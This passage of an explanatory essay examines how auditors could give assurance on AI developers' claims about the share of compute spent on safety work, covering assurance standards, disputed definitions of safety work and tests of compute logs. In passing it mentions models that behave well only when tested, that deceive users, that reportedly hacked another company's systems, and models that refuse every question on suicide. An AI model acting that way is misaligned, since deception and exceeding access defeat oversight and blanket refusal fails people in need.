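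This is a serious weakness for a compute claim, because a practitioner could meet the minimum requirements for a review by working from a company's usage log without testing whether the log covered every cluster. ISAE 3000 also lets practitioners accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, so a limited-assurance engagement under either standard is not a fraud investigation.

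But these are minimums. The level of limited assurance can range from a little more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and practitioners don't normally put a number on it. Whoever hires the practitioner can require particular procedures in the contract, including a test of whether the usage log is complete. Two clean limited-assurance reports on the same 6% figure could therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

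### The duty to do more

If a matter leads the practitioner to believe that the figure may be materially wrong, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to go beyond the original plan and gather evidence until it shows either that the matter is unlikely to make the figure materially wrong or that it does. If that evidence isn't available, the practitioner has a scope limitation and can't give a clean conclusion on the matter.

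Not every anomaly triggers the duty. In an IAASB example, a possible error of 100 units wouldn't normally require more work where materiality is 10,000. But if the criteria allow an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%, more work may be necessary, because the true rate could easily exceed the limit.

Suppose a practitioner reviewing the 6% figure checks 20 large safety projects and finds that one used 200,000 GPU-hours to train a model for a product launch. The error is below the 300,000-hour threshold, but the same mistake may appear in projects the practitioner hasn't checked. The practitioner could ask how the project got its label, look for others that the same person or software labelled, and ask the company to correct its figure.

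### The signed statements

Besides making its public assertion, management gives the practitioner written representations, usually in a letter from senior managers. Under ISAE 3000, these must confirm that the company has supplied all the relevant information it knows of, and that it measured the subject against the criteria and left out nothing relevant. The representations should be dated as close as practicable to the date of the assurance report, but not after it.

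The letter can't replace evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to find elsewhere. If usage logs exist, for example, the practitioner still has to look at them even if the finance chief has signed the letter. The practitioner also has to consider whether the signatories are likely to know the facts. For a claim about compute share, this probably means having whoever runs the clusters sign as well as the finance chief.

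The representations still have some value. A manager who might let an ambiguous press release go out may hesitate to sign a letter saying that the company has no other research clusters. A refusal is also evidence, and the practitioner then has to reconsider how far to trust the company's other answers.

### The report and its wording

In the report, the practitioner identifies the criteria, explains who was responsible for what, summarizes the work and gives the conclusion. The practitioner can let a company display a badge or symbol only if readers can easily get the full report.

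A reasonable-assurance conclusion might read, "In our opinion, the company's statement that 6% of its research GPU-hours went to safety work is, in all material respects, fairly stated." A limited-assurance conclusion might read, "Based on our work and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement is not, in all material respects, fairly stated."

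An American review would use slightly different words. According to Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020), the practitioner reports whether they are aware of any "material modifications" the subject matter needs to meet the criteria. They might write, "We are not aware of any material modifications that should be made to the company's statement."

In a positive opinion the practitioner gives a view of the figure, while in the negative form the practitioner reports only what the work turned up. The value of the negative form therefore depends on how hard the practitioner looked. A newspaper that reported a clean limited-assurance conclusion as "auditor confirms 6% safety share" would overstate it.

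IAASB tries to prevent this mistake by requiring every limited-assurance report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. A limited-assurance report also normally summarizes the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does, and may mention tests that the practitioner did not perform. AICPA (2020) also requires an informative summary of the work in a review report. These rules help people who read the whole report, but a developer's announcement may mention only that a well-known firm gave independent assurance.

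Readers may also expect too much from the engagement. The US Government Accountability Office warns in its standards for government audits, *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, that auditors don't do enough work in a review to develop findings or recommendations. A legislator who wanted to know why a developer's safety share had fallen would need a different kind of engagement.

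ISAE 3000 allows a practitioner to give reasonable assurance on one part of a claim and limited assurance on another in the same report. For example, a firm might give reasonable assurance on a developer's total compute and limited assurance on the part that went to safety. This would make sense if the total were easy to check against outside records but it were harder to test which compute counted as safety work.

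### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

A practitioner who can't give a clean conclusion chooses among three others, depending on whether the figure is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the effect is pervasive. An effect is pervasive if it spreads through the information or affects a substantial proportion of it.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
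|---|---|---|
| The figure is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The evidence is missing | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A qualified conclusion is clean "except for" a stated problem. Suppose the company reports 6 million safety hours out of 100 million, including 1 million from a rented cluster that supplied 8 million hours in total, but the practitioner can't get the cluster's usage records. The practitioner might accept the other 5 million safety hours and qualify the conclusion for the cluster. A reader could then work out that the safety share was between 5% and 13%. That range is wide, but it is still useful to someone who wants to know whether the share was at least 5%.

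An adverse conclusion means the statement is wrong. It would be appropriate if 4 million of the 6 million hours failed to meet the company's own definition of safety work, which would make the true share 2%. A disclaimer means the practitioner reaches no conclusion, perhaps because the company deleted the usage logs. A disclaimer doesn't prove that the figure is false, although readers may reasonably ask why the company deleted the logs.

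The AICPA has allowed adverse conclusions in reviews since SSAE No. 22. It now proposes to let practitioners issue a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer in a review when evidence is missing, as the Journal of Accountancy article describes. If the missing evidence could have effects that are both material and pervasive, the practitioner should withdraw if practicable and disclaim only if not.

Withdrawal protects the practitioner's reputation, but it can leave the public without a report. If the developer had hired the firm privately, outsiders might never learn that the engagement existed, so they would see the clean reports but miss some of the failures. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing the engagement before the work began.

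### Assurance over an unfinished pledge

While a pledge such as OpenAI's 20% is still running, a practitioner can test a claim about progress so far like any other claim about the past. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may also be able to give assurance on a forecast. The IAASB notes that evidence about the future is likely to be less objective, but it doesn't rule such engagements out. One of its sample reasonable-assurance opinions is that a forecast is "properly prepared" according to its criteria. If OpenAI published a schedule showing how it expected to supply the remaining compute, a practitioner could check that the schedule followed the stated method, used the correct 2023 base and added up, but couldn't promise that OpenAI would follow it.

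American practitioners have less freedom. For prospective financial statements that outsiders will use, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AT Section 301* provides for an examination, a compilation (in which the accountant helps to present the information and gives no assurance) or agreed-upon procedures, but not a review. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, goes further, telling its clients that the standards prohibit reviews of prospective financial information. CAMICO's advice isn't part of the standard, but it suggests that an American firm would refuse to give limited assurance on the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest. It's less clear whether the same limits apply to a forecast in GPU-hours, which may not count as financial information.

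The wording of a progress claim could matter too. A superseded PCAOB rule barred practitioners from reviewing whether an entity had complied with specified requirements, whereas the IAASB provides sample limited-assurance wording for compliance with a law. An American firm might therefore be more comfortable with the assertion "by September 30 the company had used 12 million GPU-hours on superintelligence alignment" than with "the company is complying with its pledge". The first assertion is also more informative, because the pledge has no schedule.

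Even a clean conclusion on progress could mislead. If OpenAI had used 60% of the promised compute with nine months left, some readers would take the assurance report as a sign that the company was on track. The practitioner could state in the report that the conclusion doesn't cover the remaining 40%. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners have no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, so a claim about the next quarter would need a new engagement.

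### ISSA 5000, the closest recent model

In November 2024, IAASB issued a full standard for another group of mostly non-financial claims. The International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 covers assurance on companies' sustainability information, such as figures for greenhouse gas emissions. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), it replaces ISAE 3000 for this kind of work and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. For a company whose reporting year starts in January, the first year is 2027.

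Until then, firms had used the general standard, ISAE 3000, for this work. FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* cites a finding that 99% of the world's largest audit firms used it or a national equivalent for sustainability assurance in 2021. A firm could similarly start work on a developer's safety share under ISAE 3000 without waiting for a standard on AI.

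To report either emissions or compute, a company has to turn records of physical activity into a total, decide which sites and suppliers to include, and convert unlike things into a common unit. ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance, and IAASB has published a separate extract for each level, according to Acts Online's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025). In the United States, AICPA's 2026 proposals include sections on examining and reviewing sustainability information, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026).

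A safety share would probably remain under ISAE 3000, unless a developer reported it as sustainability information. A dedicated standard for AI resource claims could, for instance, require practitioners to always test whether a compute total is complete, even for limited assurance. It wouldn't define what counts as safety work, because assurance standards govern how practitioners test a figure, and someone else has to write the rules for calculating it.

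## What counts as safety work, and as a share of what?

Suppose a developer sorts a week of research compute into three groups: 6% went to projects that plainly reduce risk, 84% to projects that plainly make models more capable, and 10% to dual-purpose work, which plausibly does both. The developer reports a safety share of 6% if it counts none of the dual-purpose work, 11% if it counts half, and 16% if it counts all of it. The compute was used the same way in every case, and a practitioner could give a clean conclusion on any of the three figures.

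The developer could publish the sizes of all three groups and let readers add them up themselves. That would help a great deal, but someone would still have to decide which projects belong in the middle group, and people who work on AI safety disagree about many of them.

### The contested cases

Training on human feedback is hard to classify under any definition. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, then uses those predictions to adjust the first model. This arguably counts as safety work because it gets a model to do what people want, which is much of what alignment means, and because developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for, so a developer with no interest in safety would still do it.

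A developer could count only the extra compute that the safety goal required. If a training run took 1 million GPU-hours, and would have taken 900,000 without examples of dangerous requests, the developer would count 100,000 as safety work. This is more defensible than counting all of the run or none of it. But the 900,000 figure is for a run that never happened, so the practitioner would be testing an estimate instead of a record.

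The case for counting interpretability as safety work is stronger. A researcher who can see what happens inside a model might catch one that behaves well only when it is being tested, and Anthropic included this research in its 6%. But someone who understands why a model fails at a task may also learn how to make it succeed, and a project that looked like pure safety work may turn out, long after it ends, to have improved a product. The criteria should therefore classify each project by what the company knew when it did the work. Otherwise the company would have to keep restating old figures.

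Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Developers need the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. But a test of hacking skill is partly a test of programming skill, which the developer would want to measure anyway. Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance to find its limits, and the tools they build for this can be useful in products. Dean and Larsen place evaluations under "internal inference", a category they split between capabilities and safety, so a test could be counted as either. A workable rule would be to count a test as safety work only if the company has a written policy under which the result can delay a release or require a safeguard. Tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users without being told to, would usually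 meet that rule more easily than tests of what it can do.

The dispute over runtime monitoring is mostly about which total it belongs in. A classifier that blocks a request for help with a weapon reduces risk, but it is also an operating cost that grows with sales. If a developer's customers send twice as many requests, its classifiers use about twice as much compute, even if the developer does no more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, misuse classifiers take 4% of all compute and research without significant capability benefits takes another 4%. Counting the classifiers as safety work would double the safety share of total compute from 4% to 8% but would not change the safety share of research compute.

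The monitors that watch a developer's own AI agents are harder to classify, because they run during research and let the company use more agents than it could otherwise trust. The company's safety share can also be misleading, because it would fall if engineers built a classifier that caught the same attacks with half the compute.

Information security matters for safety because a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards. But every software company protects its trade secrets, and an AI developer would guard its most valuable models even if they were harmless. One compromise is to count only security that goes beyond ordinary commercial practice, though someone would have to define ordinary practice. Keeping AI agents inside their test environments is easier to justify counting as safety work than protecting payroll data. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after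 finding that its models had hacked systems belonging to the startup Hugging Face. Because security work uses many engineers but few chips, the decision to count it could change safety's share of headcount a lot while hardly changing its share of compute.

Whether content moderation counts as safety work depends on the meaning of "safety", which is disputed. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how a term that a small group had used for catastrophic risks came to cover algorithmic bias, privacy and the diversity of generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wanted people to name the specific concern. However, one attendee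 at a White House advisory committee meeting described a growing emphasis in the industry on including more than physical harms.

Fraud and abusive images harm people now, so work against them deserves to be reported. But a reader worried about losing control of AI learns little from a total that is mostly moderation. Separate lines for catastrophic risk and everyday misuse would serve readers concerned about either.

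Some proposals define safety work even more broadly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggested in 2026 that if automated AI research passed certain risk thresholds, developers should have incentives to move resources from it to approved uses. One of these uses is research that makes further automation safer, either by improving models or by "boosting societal resilience". Helping people repair vulnerable software might qualify. Anthropic reports that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. A developer could ask to count the compute behind such work under a definition that includes resilience, but not under one limited to the safety of its own models.

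Safety research done by AI agents is the newest of the disputed cases. If agents design and run a useful alignment experiment, it would be odd to exclude it because no person did the work. As agents take over more research, a figure that excludes them would cover less of what the company does. The objection is that the compute agents use is a poor guide to how much research they complete. Suppose a researcher spends a week planning an experiment that uses 1,000 GPU-hours. If agents use 500 GPU-hours to plan it instead, recorded safety compute rises by half for the same experiment.

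Automation has the same effect on capabilities research, so the safety share depends partly on which kind of research a company automates first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety among the questions that existing data can't answer, and propose metrics to track it. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities researchers get clearer feedback on whether an idea works. Its author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to take the conclusion lightly. If the forecast is right, a developer's safety share could fall even as its safety researchers get more compute.

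### Three rules for drawing the line

Westover and Sheffield published their definition of "capabilities activities" in November 2026. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on these activities, through legislation or voluntary commitments. They therefore set three aims for the definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, the restriction should still do so if companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape it, and the definition should be simple enough that experts mostly agree on how it applies.

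They point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would meet all three aims. They chose a more complicated one because it lets companies use the remaining compute to improve safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which they think spreads power and information about what the models can do. The categories they exclude from capabilities include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider counting one or both of these as capabilities.

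Westover and Sheffield would much rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but it wouldn't work for a count of staff, where a large team matters just as much if it uses few chips.

Dean and Larsen, who published their proposal at almost the same time and for the same purpose, define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects". Dual-purpose work therefore counts as capabilities even if it mainly benefits safety. Taken literally, this definition would leave almost nothing classified as safety, since most research on AI models produces some knowledge useful for improving them. Elsewhere, the proposal sets a higher threshold. It allows non-capabilities research to have "minimal" side effects on capabilities,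 and counts internal inference as safety if it has no "significant" ones. Which threshold a company applies could determine how it classifies most of its interpretability research.

Dean and Larsen concede that they can't give a precise definition. They argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as companies can't use compute labelled as non-capabilities to make large gains in capability. That is reasonable for a policy meant to slow AI down, but a practitioner testing a safety share of 6% needs more precision, because a few misclassified projects could make the figure materially wrong.

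Anthropic's rule is narrower than either of these. As Soni reported it, the rule covers only work that helps safety and capability equally, so it is unclear how the company treated projects that lean one way. Suppose the 10% of dual-purpose work in the opening example consists of 3% that mainly helps safety, 4% that helps both equally and 3% that mainly helps capability. The safety share would be 6% under Dean and Larsen's definition. If Anthropic's method assigns each project to its main purpose and conservatively counts ties as capability work, the same company would report 9%, which is one and a half times as much.

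Subtracting capabilities work from 100% does not give the safety share under any of the three rules. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work takes 66% of total compute, made up of 64% for research and 2% that serves customers but also produces data the company later trains on. Most of the remaining 34% serves customers or sits idle, and only 4% of total compute goes to non-capabilities research. A company's announcement that "a third of our compute goes to non-capabilities work" would be true but would badly mislead many people.

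### Research compute or all compute

If an estimate of a developer's costs over half a year puts research at about 66% of its compute, then 6% of research compute is about 4% of the total. This calculation mixes one week's measured usage with half a year's estimated costs, so it gives only a rough idea of the safety share of total compute in either period. If research took 50% of compute during the measured week, the answer would be 3%, and if it took 80%, nearly 5%. (The 66% in this calculation is all research, including safety research, whereas the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example is capabilities work.)

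Research compute is the better base for judging a developer's research priorities, because serving more customers after a successful product launch doesn't lower the safety share. Total compute is better for judging how much of its capacity a developer devotes to safety. Using total compute also prevents a developer from raising its reported share by reclassifying a large training run from research to product development.

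The choice of denominator matters even more when a company changes direction. Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan for slowing AI with a second version of their hypothetical company, in which capabilities research falls from 64% of total compute to 19% and non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. Non-capabilities research nearly triples as a share of total compute, but it rises from about 6% to about 37% as a share of research compute. The cut in capabilities research would have raised that second share to about 17% even if non-capabilities research had stayed at 4% of total compute.

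Such a cut might do more for safety than extra research would. But a reader who sees the share triple will probably assume the company is doing more safety work, so the company should publish the amount of safety compute in GPU-hours, or a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours, next to any percentage.

### How the definitions fare as criteria

For assurance, a definition of safety work also has to meet the tests for suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability is probably the hardest to achieve. With the 5% relative tolerance from the earlier example, a reported share of 6% could be off by at most 0.3 percentage points. When dual-purpose work takes 10% of research compute, two practitioners' answers would differ materially if they disagreed about more than 3% of the dual-purpose compute. "Work that advances safety" is far too vague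 to meet that limit, and even "work with no significant capabilities effects" is probably too vague.

A developer could test how reliable its definition is before hiring a practitioner. It could have two teams separately classify the same 100 project descriptions, then weight their disagreements by compute. If the teams' totals were 5% and 8%, the definition would need more work. The usual remedy is a list of decided examples, such as "Training a model to refuse requests for malware counts, and training it to follow formatting instructions doesn't", which are much easier to apply than a general principle. The developer would have to add to the list as research changed, and recalculate old figures under the new list so that readers could compare them with later ones.

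All three rules are deliberately biased toward classifying work as capabilities. This suits a limit on capabilities work, where the danger is that some of that work escapes the limit, but it is less suitable for a reader who wants to know how much a company does for safety. The bias also affects some safety methods more than others. A developer that works on safety mainly by training its models differently would report a lower share than one that spends the same amount on interpretability, and it might be tempted to move researchers toward whichever methods count. The simplest correction is to report the share as a minimum. "At least 6% of research compute went to safety work" fairly describes a figure that leaves out the doubtful cases, whereas "6% went to safety work" suggests that the rest did nothing for safety.

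Complete criteria have to say how the company counted monitoring, security and moderation, even if it left them out. To be understandable, the criteria also have to stay accurate when shortened. Within a day of the release of Anthropic's 6% figure, press accounts disagreed about what it measured, so a definition that takes several pages also needs a one-sentence version that the company is willing to defend.

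### Counting publications instead

An outsider can avoid the company's definitions by classifying what it publishes. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each post or paper was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

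The share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke thought the results conflicted with Anthropic's reputation as the developer most committed to safety. He acknowledged that a title reveals little about a project, and that the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a year's work by 20 people. The companies also publish differently, since DeepMind's index lists research papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to feature on their websites. Finke suggested that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, and that its product teams might have become more vocal.

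Readers who replied to Finke's post found two larger problems. One pointed out that the study had missed a separate alignment site, where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear exclusively. This omission would make Anthropic's safety share too low. Another argued that developers rarely publish research that improves their leading models, while DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to those models. The unpublished capabilities research would make every company's safety share too high.

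The second effect could be very large. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects of equal size. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capabilities projects, 47% of its publications are about safety, compared with 10% of its projects. Publication counts can still show which safety topics a company works on, and a practitioner could ask why a company that claims a large safety programme has published little safety research. But they can't substitute for measuring compute or staff time, so the downward trend Finke reports for Anthropic is weak evidence that its safety resources declined.

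### Does a resource share say anything about safety?

The remaining test is relevance, which even a precise figure can fail. Most readers care about the results of safety work, but a share of resources measures only what a company puts into it. The best-known attempt to connect the two is a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* argues that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal gives readers a benchmark for reported shares, and it reflects a sensible judgment that safety research has fallen far behind.

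Anthropic's 6% and that target measure different things, so the 6% doesn't show that Anthropic is at less than a fifth of the target. A budget includes salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than the alignment, interpretability and evaluations that Anthropic's figure included. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on research staff. If 6% of the compute and half of the staff spending go to safety, the total is $1.48 billion, or about 15% of the budget. Even if every researcher worked on safety, the share would be only about 25%, so the developer would also have to give safety more compute to reach the target.

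The main objection to judging developers by compute is that much safety work needs little of it. Anthropic made this point when it published the 6% figure, as Infobae reported. A talented team might spend a year on a proof about how a training method behaves, or on a plan for responding to an incident, and use almost no GPU-hours. A low compute share is therefore weak evidence that a developer is neglecting safety.

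It is still some evidence, because other safety research does need a lot of compute, including experiments on training very large models in safer ways. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that a shortage of compute had held back their more ambitious ideas. Agents that do safety research will need compute too. A compute figure is most informative alongside a staff figure and the number of requests for safety compute that the company turned down. A company that gives safety research 4% of its compute and refuses no requests may be supporting its safety researchers better than one that gives 8% and has a long queue of requests.

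Any target also gives developers a reason to relabel work. If the company in the opening example had promised a safety share of at least 10%, it could reach it by reclassifying four percentage points of dual-purpose work as safety, without changing any experiments. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capabilities compute among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception. A manager who needs more chips and knows the company has reserved some for safety will naturally describe a project in the terms most likely to get them. The total could be badly inflated even though each description might be defensible.

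Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Outside researchers could then see what the label covers. A company could also recalculate each new figure under the previous period's definition. If its safety share rose from 6% to 10% under the new definition but only to 6.5% under the old one, readers would know that most of the increase came from relabelling.

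Measuring how safe models are, instead of the resources spent on safety, doesn't remove the risk of mislabelling. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of compute used to train the models. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper called "safetywashing". The paper proposed limiting the term "AI safety" in machine learning research to clearly stated goals that researchers can separate, by measurement, from general improvements in capability.

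The correlation doesn't prove that the benchmarks were worthless. A more knowledgeable model may make fewer harmful mistakes, and users benefit whatever the cause. The results also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, so the correlations may no longer hold. The proposed test is still useful for resource claims, because it checks whether a project improves something that scale alone wouldn't have improved. Westover and Sheffield also try to separate safety from capabilities, but they classify activities instead, and they acknowledge that some classifications will be wrong.

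Anthropic answered part of the criticism in November 2026, when it published recommendations for safety evaluations, which Ryan summarized in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It said evaluations should measure whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, instead of only testing what the model can do. It also warned against relying on how often a model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic recommended checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. This advice addresses the gap between a benchmark and the harm it is supposed to represent. It doesn't remove the overlap with general capability, since a more capable model may also be better at judging whether a question comes from a nurse or a poisoner.

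Outcome claims can also be harder to assure than resource claims. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) defines success against the company's charter with five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". This goal is far more important than any percentage of GPU-hours, but nobody has yet written criteria for "solved" that two competent practitioners could apply to the same evidence and expect to agree.

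## How could an auditor test a claim about compute?

A developer's compute figure comes from a very large number of automatic log entries. Most research jobs go through a scheduler, software that decides which chips run each job and when. If a researcher uses 512 chips for 20 hours, the scheduler logs 10,240 GPU-hours with the researcher's username and usually a project name. To calculate the safety share, the company labels each project, for example as "safety" or "capabilities", and divides the hours used by safety projects by the total.

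Errors can enter at every step. An auditor finds them by comparing each record with a source that the same error wouldn't have affected. For example, an auditor can't use the scheduler's log to check whether the total is complete, because a cluster that never reported to the scheduler is missing from both the log and the total.

| Record | What an auditor could compare it with | Error the comparison could reveal |
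|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Supplier contracts, delivery records, a visit to the data center | Chips that the company owns or rents but didn't list |
| Cloud invoices | The chip inventory, and usage statements that the provider sends directly to the auditor | A rented cluster missing from the inventory |
| Scheduler logs | Hardware readings of chip activity, electricity use | Jobs that ran outside the scheduler, or hours that the company counted twice |
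| User and team records | Personnel lists for the same dates | Jobs credited to the wrong team |
| Project labels | Code, datasets, project proposals, and what the company did with the results | Other work labelled as safety |
| Published percentage | The auditor's own calculation from the log entries | Wrong dates, totals or chip conversions |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Suppliers have their own reasons to keep accurate records of the chips they deliver, and they have little stake in a customer's safety share. For project labels, the auditor mostly has to compare one of the company's documents with another. If the dates on those documents show that someone changed a project's label to "safety" shortly before the measured week, the auditor should ask why.

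An auditor can check the labels against team records, though the check is imperfect. A member of the safety team may spend a week helping with a product launch, and someone on a product team may run a safety experiment. If a job's label doesn't match its owner's team, the auditor has reason to look at the job but can't conclude that the label is wrong.

### Two errors with the same effect

Suppose a developer logs 10 million GPU-hours of research in a week, labels 600,000 of them as safety work, and reports a safety share of 6%. If a tenth of the labelled hours were not safety work, the correct total is 540,000 hours and the share is 5.4%.

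If instead all the labels are right but the logs capture only 90% of the company's research compute, the true total is about 11.1 million hours. The safety share is again 5.4% if the missing hours include no safety work. Either error alone would be material under the earlier tolerance of 0.3 percentage points, and together they would lower the share to about 4.9%.

The auditor has to look for these errors in opposite directions. To find mislabelled hours, the auditor traces the 600,000 hours in the log back to evidence of what the jobs did. To find missing hours, the auditor starts with the chips and checks that each one appears in the log.

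Counting the missing hours can raise or lower the share. If safety work made up 12% of them, the true share would be 6.6%, and the company would have understated its safety work. The auditor therefore needs to know what the missing chips were used for as well as how many there were.

The basic test for missing hours is to reconcile the logs with the total GPU-hours available. If the company had 100,000 chips for all 168 hours of the week, it had 16.8 million GPU-hours. The logs might account for 10 million hours of research and 5 million of serving customers, and the company might estimate that chips sat idle for 1.2 million. That leaves 600,000 hours unexplained, which is 3.6% of the total but as much as all the safety work. If those hours were research and none of it was safety work, safety's true share of research compute would be just under 5.7%.

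An auditor needs separate evidence of idle time. If the company calculated it by subtracting logged hours from available hours, the reconciliation would always balance and would test nothing. Readings of chip activity or electricity use would provide an independent estimate, although a chip can draw power while doing little useful work.

### How many jobs to check

Checking every safety job may take too long, so the auditor might test a random sample. For example, the auditor could divide the 600,000 labelled hours into 6,000 units of 100 GPU-hours and pick 59 at random. If 5% or more of the units were wrong, the chance of picking 59 correct ones would be at most 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. An auditor who finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the units are wrong, and 59 is the smallest sample that supports this conclusion.

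In this example, a 5% error rate would mean 30,000 mislabelled hours and a true share of 5.7%, which is the edge of the tolerance. If the auditor finds one error in a sample of 59, they can rule out only error rates above about 8%, and the true share could be as low as 5.5%. To rule out error rates above 5%, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one error.

The calculation works only if the units are the same size, and jobs aren't. If the company had 2,000 safety jobs and one of them used 200,000 GPU-hours, a random sample of 59 jobs would have a 3% chance of including it. If the company had mislabelled that job, the true share would be 4%, and the auditor would probably miss the error.

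Sampling units of compute instead of jobs would almost certainly catch it, since about 20 of the 59 units would come from that one job. But most of those 20 picks would be redundant, because checking the job once covers them all. An auditor would do better to examine every large job and sample the rest. If the five largest projects used 400,000 hours and the auditor checked all five, an error-free sample of 59 units from the other 200,000 hours would limit the remaining error to 10,000 hours, or 0.1 percentage points of the safety share.

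Such a sample covers only hours that the company labelled as safety work, so it can't reveal safety work labelled as something else or hours missing from the log. The auditor must also be able to tell whether each unit is labelled correctly, which is difficult if the definition of safety work is vague.

Limited assurance may not require a sample like this. The general international standard sets no sample size, and a practitioner might rely on interviews and comparisons with earlier figures. Earlier figures are a poor guide at companies growing as quickly as Anthropic, whose spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was 329% higher than a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Unless the assurance report describes a sample, readers can't infer from a clean limited-assurance conclusion that the error rate is below 5%.

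### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The November 2026 proposal by Dean and Larsen would give auditors much better records. Each developer would keep a database that accounts for all its compute in GPU-hours. Every entry would list the chip type, the time window, and the person or account responsible. The rest of the metadata would depend on whether the job was research and development, serving customers, internal inference (running models for the company's own use) or monitoring.

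For research jobs, the company would record the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the output is used to train another model. It would also keep transcripts, except for customers whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. Each monitoring entry would list the jobs being monitored.

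These details allow checks that a total alone doesn't. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample log records 96,000 GPU-hours on a training script and a dataset of web text. An auditor could open the script and see whether it fits the project's label. An auditor could also use the links between agents and jobs to trace a job back to the agent that launched it, which would help test claims about AI-directed research, such as Anthropic's 12%. If a model usually processes 130,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per GPU-hour but one inference entry shows only 10,000, the chips may have been doing something else for much of that time.

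The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. This can greatly change the safety share. Suppose the hypothetical company ran all 600,000 safety hours on H100s and divided the other 9.4 million hours equally between H100s and a chip that does three times as much work per hour. The safety share would be 6% of raw GPU-hours but only 3.1% of H100-equivalent hours. The number of chips can also be ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two GPUs. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that readers can repeat the calculation with different ones.

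People and AI models would share the work of classifying jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities. Using AI seems unavoidable with so many entries, but a classifier can be very accurate and still produce a bad total. If it correctly identified 95% of the 600,000 safety hours and wrongly labelled 2% of the other 9.4 million as safety, it would count 570,000 real safety hours and 188,000 false ones. The company would report a safety share of 7.6% instead of 6%. An auditor should therefore have people check separate samples of the jobs that the classifier labelled as safety and the jobs that it didn't.

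The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines that it keeps ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that aren't in use yet.

The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and explain how it made and audited the estimate. A third-party auditor would verify this disclosure. The company would also have to publish an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. This would be more useful to readers than the negative wording of a limited-assurance report, which doesn't indicate how large the remaining error might be.

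For each disclosure, the company would randomly choose the 30 or so projects it describes, in proportion to their compute, which is close to picking equal-sized units in the earlier example. If an auditor checked 30 picks and found no errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 9.5%. Two disclosures would provide 60 picks, which would lower that limit to 5% if none contained errors and the error rate was the same in both disclosures. But readers would see only the company's descriptions, so someone would still have to compare them with the code and data.

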